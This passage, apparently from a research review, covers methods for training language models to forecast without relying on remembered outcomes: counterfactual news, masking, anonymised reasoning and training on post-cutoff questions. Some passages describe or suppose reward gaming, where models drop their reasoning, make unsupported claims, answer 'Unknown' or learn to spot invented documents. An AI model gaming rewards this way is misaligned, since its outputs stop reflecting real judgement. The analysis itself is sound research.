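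After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 77.1% on the main test, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. Mule and colleagues kept the methods in the training and test sets separate but did not separate them by date, so recall could have helped both models. Their two other tests come closer to measuring transfer:

- On Wen and colleagues' later pairs, the best version of Qwen3-8B scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for untrained GPT-4.1.
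- On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, no trained version scored above 49.1%. GPT-5 scored 46.0%.

Mule and colleagues count the result in other fields as a success because they put chance at 25% and Qwen3-8B scored at most 12.6% before training. But training also taught the model to choose the same idea when the order of the pair was switched, which it did more than 85% of the time on the main test. A model that had learned only this consistency could score close to 50% in a new field without being able to judge ideas there. The model could also have recalled some of the answers, because these pairs come from papers published in 2024 or later and Qwen3's knowledge may extend into 2024.

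Some versions used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +3 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. One stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. Another shortened its explanations to claims such as one idea being "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates. The reward also gave no incentive for stating honest probabilities, which is the main skill a forecaster needs.

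Neither study tested its models on elections, conflicts or markets, so researchers have trained models on comparisons for only one narrow kind of forecast. A direct test would be to train a model on old comparisons from many subjects, then score its probabilities on general questions from after its cutoff.

### Inventing the opposite outcome

Lee and colleagues' other proposal makes memory an unreliable guide. It mixes real past events with counterfactual ones, which are invented versions that end the other way, so that the model has to read the evidence to find out where events are heading. Their example is the third launch of SpaceX's Starship rocket in March 2024, which they count as a success. Its counterfactual version is a failure. The procedure has three steps:

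1. Choose a divergence date, when the outcome was still open. The researcher asks a model how likely the event looked on various past dates and picks one with enough uncertainty, such as a date in January 2024 when success looked 60% likely.
2. Generate documents dated after the divergence date that lead to the opposite outcome. They should follow in chronological order and look like real news. In the Starship example, reports of problems in engine tests might precede the failed launch.
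3. Pose the question on a day between the divergence date and the resolution date. The model's search results contain real documents up to the divergence date and invented ones after it.

The 60% also determines how often to use the invented version. Lee and colleagues say only that sampling should follow this probability, to limit the distortion of how often events happen. One way to do this is to draw each outcome again at random. Take 100 events that each had a 60% chance on their divergence dates, 60 of which happened. Whatever really occurred, the training version of each event ends in yes with a probability of 60%:

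| Real outcome | Ends in yes in training | Ends in no in training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (60 events) | 36 real | 24 invented |
| No (40 events) | 24 invented | 16 real |

In training, 60 of the 100 events still end in yes, so 60% remains the best forecast on the divergence date. Memory doesn't help, because the share that ends in yes is 60% whether or not the model remembers the event happening. Reversing a random half of the events would make memory equally useless, but only 50 would end in yes, and the model would learn to forecast 50%.

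With this protection, the real outcome cannot help the model on the divergence date, so it also cannot teach the model anything about that date. The model learns only to reproduce the 60% estimate. It can still learn about the world, but only from the real documents after the divergence date, which show how later evidence relates to what actually happened.

The estimate may be contaminated if the model that supplies it has memorized the outcomes. Suppose that model assigns a probability of 90% to events that happened and 10% to events that did not. The random draw would then match the real outcome 90% of the time, and training would again reward recall. A prediction-market price from the divergence date would be safer, but only some events had a market.

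Another problem is that the invented documents reproduce patterns the text generator has learned, whether or not they are true. In the example, 48 of the 100 events are invented. If the generator usually puts engine problems before failed launches, the trained model will learn to expect the same. The outcome is also set before the generator writes, so it may make the warning signs too clear. Suppose real launches with engine problems fail 60% of the time, but the model learns to forecast 95%. Its expected Brier score on those launches would be 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. Real documents in the mix would correct some of this error.

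The model might also learn to recognise invented news, then predict the remembered outcome when the documents look real and the opposite when they look invented. If it could tell them apart 80% of the time and gave its predictions 80% probability, its average Brier score would be about 0.16, compared with 0.24 for an honest forecast of 60%. Reinforcement learning would therefore encourage it to look for signs that documents are invented.

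Lee and colleagues recommend checking that the invented articles match the style of real ones. That may not be enough, because a model that remembers a successful launch can tell that a report of serious engine trouble doesn't fit. A researcher could instead have the generator write every document after the divergence date, including those that lead to the real outcome. This would remove the difference between real and invented evidence, but all of that evidence would then depend on the generator's beliefs.

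Lee and colleagues cite related evidence from question answering. Neeman and colleagues (2023) changed the answers inside documents and trained models on the altered versions. This training could make models rely more on the documents and invent fewer facts. But those documents stated the answer, while a forecaster has to infer a probability from documents that don't. Lee and colleagues only propose their forecasting procedure and report no experiment with it.

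### Hiding names and dates

Masking replaces the names, places, numbers and dates in a text with placeholders, so that the model cannot connect the text to an event in its training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested a version called entity neutering, in which a language model removes the identifying details. They applied it to the opening statements of earnings calls, where executives discuss a company's results with investors. They then asked GPT-4o to name the company and the date.

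One statement came from Ethan Allen, an American furniture company. The masked text contained phrases such as "location x" and "number a%", but GPT-4o correctly named the company and the first quarter of 2018. The text still mentioned a retail division, design centres and a recent change in tax law, which probably helped. GPT-4o named the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the right quarter and year for 92% of Apple's. It named the company in 66% of calls from other large companies and 32% of calls from small ones.

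News headlines were harder to identify. Given a month of masked headlines about one company, GPT-4o named the company 21% of the time and the year 20% of the time. It also named the company for 29% of the 133 sets of headlines from after its cutoff, so it can identify a company without having memorised the text. This matters because a model that identifies the company and the approximate date can use anything it learned in training about what happened next.

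How well masking works depends on the masking method and on the model trying to identify what was masked. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) compares two methods on earnings calls, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini to identify the companies and dates. When a program tagged and masked names and similar details, GPT-4o-mini still identified 67% of the companies. When a language model did the masking, GPT-4o-mini identified 9% of the companies and 3% of the dates, even though less of the text was masked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues' higher figures may be partly due to GPT-4o being more capable.

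Price data is easier to disguise than prose. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of trading programs, replaces stock tickers with aliases and calendar dates with a count of days, including in the model's search results. Ten attempts to undo the masking each recovered both the ticker and the date in at most 1.5% of cases.

Masking can fail even when the model cannot name the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the model may still recognise the state of an industry or the economy. For example, a masked text about closed offices and delayed shipments might suggest 2020.

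*SocietyBench* (2026) tests how much real names help models forecast. It disguises five real events, including a dispute over TikTok's ownership in the United States, and shifts their dates by up to 180 days. Restoring the real names and dates changed the models' calibration score by only 1.0 point on average. *SocietyBench* interprets this as evidence that the forecasts did not depend on remembered identities. However, the change could also be small if the models had recognised the events despite the disguise, because the real names would then have added little information.

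Masking can also remove evidence that a forecaster needs. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a headline about Instagram testing a new feature while TikTok's future is uncertain. After masking, the headline could describe two unknown start-ups, and the sensible forecast might be quite different. A model trained on masked questions would get no practice using what it knows about particular companies or countries, knowledge it would need for real forecasts.

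Removing company names sometimes helps. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Glasserman and Lin in which anonymised headlines led to better forecasts than the originals, even for the period covered by the training data. The model's general knowledge about a company seems to have hurt its forecasts more than its memory of what happened helped them.

### Reducing news to anonymous reasoning

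In June 2025, Lopez-Lira and colleagues proposed removing the event as well. GPT-4o first describes how a piece of news could affect the company, using only economic reasoning. A smaller model then masks any remaining names. The headline "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" becomes a passage about how a product launch in a new location could bring in customers, lower unit costs and diversify revenue. GPT-4o reads only this passage and predicts whether the share price will rise or fall between the market's open and close that day.

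They tried this on seven large technology companies, using news from January 2000 to May 2024. Accuracy ranged from 50.6% for Microsoft to 57.9% for Meta and averaged about 53.5% over 5,256 predictions. When they asked GPT-4o to identify the source of the passages, it never found the exact date and found the year only 4% to 9% of the time. It was better at identifying the company, though it was right only 2% of the time for Nvidia, compared with 52% for Tesla.

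These results show that the passages hide dates well, but the predictions could still reflect hindsight, because GPT-4o reads the original headline, including the company's name, when it writes the passage. If its training data showed that a product succeeded, it may describe the launch more favourably. The Kindle passage lists only benefits. The masking model then removes the names but leaves the favourable tone. Most of the test period also falls before GPT-4o's cutoff, so some of the small advantage over guessing could come from memory. A model trained only on earlier text could write the passages instead, though perhaps less well.

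The abstract and introduction of the November 2025 version no longer mention the proposal. They recommend testing forecasts on events after the cutoff or using models trained only on earlier text.

All these masking experiments tested finished models rather than training a forecaster on masked questions. Outcome-based reinforcement learning would reward a model for working out which event a masked text describes, so a model that can't identify the event at the start of training might learn to do so after thousands of rewarded attempts. Anyone who trains on masked questions would need to repeat the identification test during training to check whether the model is getting better at it.

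## What has training achieved when the model did not know the outcomes?

To use questions whose outcomes are not in a model's original training data, researchers can train a current model only on recent questions or an older model on older ones. Most have used recent questions. Training has improved their models' forecasts, but the models still do worse than prediction markets where researchers have compared the two.

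### Yes-or-no questions

Turtel and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for the Polymarket experiment introduced at the start. They tested it on 1,265 questions, all with question dates after the last training question had resolved. They kept only test questions scheduled to close before they built the dataset, and removed any for which OpenAI's o3 found later information in the headlines.

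| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with GRPO, without the division by spread | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| After training with ReMax, a related algorithm | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. With ReMax, training closed 39% of the original gap in Brier score between the model and the market. Both trained versions in the table used 100,000 machine-written questions as well as the 10,000 from Polymarket, and the ReMax score comes from averaging seven forecasts per question. ReMax with only the Polymarket questions scored 0.199, so the extra questions and the averaging together improved the score by 0.009, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

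The same company, Lightning Rod Labs, later trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on fewer questions (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *Future-as-Label*). A program wrote the 5,120 training questions from news articles, and their question dates ran from July 2024 to January 2025. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The test questions were dated February 2025 onward. Training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from Metaculus, and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 machine-written questions. Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger with no forecasting training, scored 0.211 and 0.226 on the same two sets.

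The untrained Qwen3-32B had barely beaten a constant forecast of 50%, so some of this improvement was easy to get. If about 30% of the Metaculus questions resolved yes, which is close to the site's usual share, always answering 30% would score 0.21. Learning to do that would account for more than half of the improvement. The trained model still did better than 0.21, so it probably learned more than the base rate.

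A third result comes from *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, which Thinking Machines published in March 2026. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions with the Brier score as the reward. A separate system researched each question beforehand and saved its findings as a fixed prompt. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen, and a program calculated the probability from them.

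Mantic measured the results on a logarithmic scale where always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A forecaster would get those two scores by always assigning the actual outcome a probability of 65% and 69%, respectively. When the model did not have the research and the scenario tools, training added only about 3 points.

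This test is less strict than the other two because its questions came from the second quarter of 2025, while the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. A training question from autumn 2025, or the research attached to it, could have taught the model how some of that spring's events turned out.

### Open-ended questions from the news

Chandak and colleagues created OpenForecaster by training Qwen3-8B on the 52,183 filtered news questions in OpenForesight and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Most of the training questions ask for a name or a place, which created a problem with the reward.

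Under the Brier score for short answers described earlier, a guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns only 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for stating no confidence. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Rewarding accuracy alone produced more correct answers, but the model's stated probabilities were so poor that it would have scored better by always stating zero confidence.

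The final reward is the Brier score plus one point for a correct answer, which raises the average reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525. The extra point does not depend on the stated probability, so the model still earns the highest average reward by stating its true confidence. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time, and it was more accurate than with the Brier score alone.

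Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on 302 questions from May to August 2025, based on reporting from five news outlets that they had not used for training. It got a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though some other large models were more accurate. It was also the most accurate model on 86 questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, OpenForecaster beat several larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss-120b did much better than OpenForecaster.

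They also checked whether the model's probabilities for related questions about events up to 2028 were consistent. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100%. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but the table in the appendix shows overall improvements of 15% and 4%. Training made the model less consistent on both measures when the check compared an event with its negation.

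### Training a model to do its own research

In the experiments above, another system chose the model's evidence. *Forecast-Dojo*, the replay environment with a frozen news archive, lets the model search for itself. As a first test of training, it recorded how a large Qwen3 model researched and forecast 1,028 events from August 2025 to February 2026, then trained a smaller Qwen3 model to imitate those records. On 230 events from March to May 2026, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749.

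These scores are on the scale from 0 to 2, where giving every option an equal probability scored 0.771 on the same events. Training took the model from much worse than this baseline to slightly better. But on yes-or-no events, the trained model scored 0.539, which is worse than the 0.5 from always answering 50%.

AlphaBet used reinforcement learning on the same 1,028 training events and got much better results. Ye and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air, an openly released model with 106 billion parameters. In the main version, the model researched each event from scratch on several dates before the outcome, and each forecast received its own reward. An event could therefore supply about four training tasks, for a total of 3,965. A second version let the model carry a notebook from one date to the next, and a third used only one date per event.

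| Forecaster | Brier score on *Forecast-Dojo* events | Brier score on FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained with Chandak and colleagues' method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates with a notebook | 0.630 | 0.545 |
| AlphaBet, several dates without a notebook | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |
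| Market price | 0.498 | not reported |

The best version closed about 45% of the original gap to the market. Training on several dates instead of one helped early forecasts most, improving the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the market settled but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The notebook did not help, perhaps because training did not reward the model for notes that improved later forecasts.

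To find out what GLM-4.5-Air had learned, Ye and colleagues tested its searching and forecasting separately. They saved the articles it found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each collection without tools. Every model did slightly better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained version of GLM-4.5-Air did better than the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had articles.

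Most of the measured improvement was in turning evidence into probabilities, and more than half of that part appeared even when the model was given no evidence. Much of what a model learns from outcome training may be how confident to be, along with facts and base rates from the training events. These results come from a single model, so the proportions could differ for others.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

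Levy trained models on questions that were still open, so they could not have known the outcomes. He took the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions, had an online search model summarise the news on each, and rewarded small Qwen 2.5 models for forecasting close to the current market price. Prices are available immediately, so he did not have to wait for the questions to resolve. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's forecasts were closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were.

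Levy got weaker results from resolved questions and concludes that market prices make better training targets than outcomes. AlphaBet and the other successful studies show that outcomes can work well, at least with larger models or more questions. The price method also has limits, because matching the market does not show that a model can forecast better than it, and a search model with internet access may have included betting odds in its summaries.

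Researchers could apply the same idea to old questions, though Levy did not try it. If a market gave an event a 60% chance on the question date, they could reward the model for answering 60%, whatever happened later. A model that remembered the outcome and answered 99% would receive less reward than one that weighed the evidence. Memory would still help a little, because events that happened usually had higher prices beforehand. The method also needs old markets with enough trading, which are much scarcer than old news articles.

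### How ignorant were the models?

A model's release date is the safest limit on what it could have learned, but only two of these studies applied that limit to every training question.

| Study | Model | Released | Dates of training questions | Dates of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | January 2024 to April 2025 | May to August 2025 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | July 2024 to January 2025 | February 2025 onward |
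| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | August 2024 to December 2025 | April to June 2025 |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | Qwen3-30B | July 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | March to May 2026 |
| AlphaBet | GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | March to May 2026 |

Qwen3 is the hardest case because its developer states no cutoff. When prompted for one, the models commonly output October 2023 or June 2024. If the training data ended in October 2023, Qwen3-8B's data could not have included any of the OpenForesight outcomes. If it ended in June 2024, six of the 16 months of training questions came before the cutoff, or about 19,600 questions if they were evenly spread. Models' outputs about their cutoffs are unreliable, so the data could also have continued into early 2025.

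Chandak and colleagues accept that some training questions may concern events from before the model's knowledge cutoff. They note that Qwen3 usually treats events from 2024 as still to come, which suggests it learned little about that year. But this does not rule out memory, because a model can recall an outcome and still misjudge the current date. A better check would be to test Qwen3 on the training questions before this training, without any articles, and plot its accuracy by month. A fall in accuracy partway through 2024 would suggest it remembered some earlier outcomes.

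The recorded resolution dates of the training questions are also unreliable, so some events dated to early 2024 probably happened in 2023.

Their experiment with Llama 3.1 8B is cleaner. Meta released the model in July 2024 and states a cutoff of December 2023, just before the first OpenForesight questions resolved. Even if later stages of training added some newer material, it could not have included the outcomes of the nine months of questions from August 2024 onward, provided their dates are correct. Training on OpenForesight raised Llama's accuracy on the test questions by 25 percentage points, and it overtook Qwen3-235B.

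Chandak and colleagues point out that Llama performed poorly to begin with and, unlike Qwen3, had not already had reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, so this large gain should not be credited to Llama's not knowing the outcomes. The result still shows that training can produce a large improvement when the model probably knew very few of the outcomes. With 302 test questions, the standard error of a model's accuracy is less than three percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gain of 25 points.

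### Why later test questions protect the result

Qwen3-8B's test results remain credible even if it remembered some training outcomes. All the test questions resolved after April 2025, when its weights were already public, so it could not have remembered their outcomes. If training had only taught it to recall outcomes, it would not have improved on these questions. Training on any questions it remembered was most likely wasted or harmful, so the reported improvement is probably smaller than it could have been.

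This protects the finding that training helped. It doesn't show that training on questions whose outcomes the model remembers is harmless, because the same training without those questions might have helped more.

Learning to forecast is also different from learning recent facts. A model trained on the outcomes of questions from 2024 and early 2025 learns who won elections, who runs which companies and who holds which offices. For Llama, whose knowledge cutoff was in 2023, such facts could help with many questions about the summer of 2025. A forecaster can legitimately use them, but an improvement that came from them would not show better judgement. Comparing this model with one trained only on news of the same events would separate the two effects.

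*Future-as-Label* guards less well than Chandak and colleagues' test against the model already knowing the outcomes. It says that all its training events resolved after the model's cutoff, but Qwen3 has no stated cutoff, and the test period begins in February 2025, almost three months before the model's release. Qwen3-32B might therefore have seen some test outcomes. Its scores before training suggest that it made little use of any such knowledge, since a model that openly recalled the answers would have done much better than 0.247. Training could still have taught it to use that knowledge. Scoring only the test questions from May 2025 onward would settle whether this affected the results.

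Forecast-Dojo's imitation experiment and AlphaBet avoid these difficulties by training only on questions from after the models' release. Their test questions all come after their training questions. AlphaBet is the strongest evidence so far that outcome-based reinforcement learning improves forecasts when the model cannot have known any of the outcomes.

### Would more questions help?

Chandak and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on subsets of OpenForesight of different sizes and compared the best version from each run on the test questions. Accuracy and Brier score kept improving as the training set grew, up to the full set of about 52,000 questions. This is the most direct evidence that a shortage of questions limits training, and so the best reason to add older ones.

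The earlier estimate was that news from before 2024 could supply a few hundred thousand more questions. Adding 300,000 to OpenForesight would make it nearly seven times as large, which is almost three doublings. If each doubling continued to help about as much as the last, the extra questions would be worth having. But the experiment covers only one small model and one set of recent months. If some of the improvement came from learning recent facts, questions from 2017 would help less than the same number from 2024, even if the model remembered none of the 2017 outcomes.

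Other results suggest that the number of questions matters less than how researchers use them. For comparison with AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues used Chandak and colleagues' method to train GLM-4.5-Air on the large set of recent news questions described earlier. As the table above shows, this made the model slightly worse on the *Forecast-Dojo* events, while AlphaBet improved it with only 1,028 events. A likely reason is that Chandak and colleagues' method trains the model on evidence it did not find itself. After this training, the model made an average of 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. AlphaBet's training events also came from the same prediction market as the *Forecast-Dojo* test events, which probably helped.

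In AlphaBet, asking about each event on several dates instead of one improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626 without adding any events. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, but the version with several dates also did better on FutureX. Laboratories could therefore get more from the recent questions they already have before turning to older ones.

Mantic's model stopped improving before training ended, even though its training set had only about 10,000 questions. The next steps Thinking Machines lists include harder questions, larger models, and letting the model search during training. Older questions could help if they are harder or cover different conditions, but adding easy ones might achieve little.

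### Using an older model

Researchers can also get more questions by keeping an older model. The two news datasets supply between 3,260 and 7,450 questions a month. At those rates, the 33 months from Llama 3.1's stated cutoff to the end of September 2026 could supply about 108,000 to 246,000 questions that require no simulated ignorance.

Models old enough not to know the outcomes start out weaker and have older background knowledge. Training can make up for some of this, since the trained Llama model overtook much larger and newer models on Chandak and colleagues' test. But newer models keep improving. On the *Forecast-Dojo* events, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.554 with research tools and no forecasting training as part of the test, which is better (lower) than the 0.626 that AlphaBet's best version scored on the same events. The two papers' set-ups differ slightly, and one model that both tested,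 Kimi K2.5, scored 0.637 in one and 0.663 in the other. That difference is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and AlphaBet.

An older model might also be used to train a newer one. Chandak and colleagues tried a small version of this with Grok-3-Mini, an xAI model with a stated cutoff of June 2024. They had it write out its reasoning on 10,000 questions from January to March 2025, trained Qwen3-8B to imitate that reasoning, and then applied their usual reinforcement learning. The resulting model was more accurate and much better calibrated than one trained without the imitation step, though its Brier score was slightly worse. The same approach could let a new model learn from an older model's reasoning about questions whose outcomes only the new model knows. Imitation would not reward the new model for recalling the outcomes, but later reinforcement learning on the same questions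 would.

Questions from 2015 require a model whose knowledge ends by then. No capable language model existed at the time, so researchers would have to train one now on text from before that date. *DatedGPT* trains twelve such models, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web pages, selected by the date a crawler collected them. Training each one took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 processors.

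The models also had to learn to follow instructions without picking up later facts. Existing collections of example answers were unsuitable because people or modern language models wrote them and may have included later knowledge. The developers instead had a current model turn web pages from each period into about 60,000 questions and answers. That model could use only words from the page and a fixed list of connecting words, and a program rejected any answer that broke this rule.

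An early cutoff did little harm to general ability. On seven standard tests, the 2013 model averaged 39.4% and the 2024 model 41.8%. The models' small size is a bigger problem. The 2013, 2017 and 2024 models all scored between 23% and 24% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. In the paper's comparison, the 2024 model from PIT, a similar series with 4 billion parameters, did no better.

These models can still extract some information about the future from news. The developers asked them whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. For each year's headlines, they used a model whose training data ended before that year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the model's rating was associated with a next-day return that was 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated headlines from all years, including those its training data covered, the difference was 0.330 percentage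 points. Most of the measured predictive power therefore remained when the model could not have known the outcomes.

Rating a headline is much easier than researching an election and stating a probability, and none of the forecasting studies described here used reinforcement learning on a model of this kind. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only reasoning that a model already produces some of the time, and a model that does no better than guessing on MMLU probably produces very little reasoning worth strengthening. Levy's 1.5-billion-parameter model shows that small models can learn to turn a news summary into a reasonable probability, but he started from a commercial developer's model that had no strict early cutoff.
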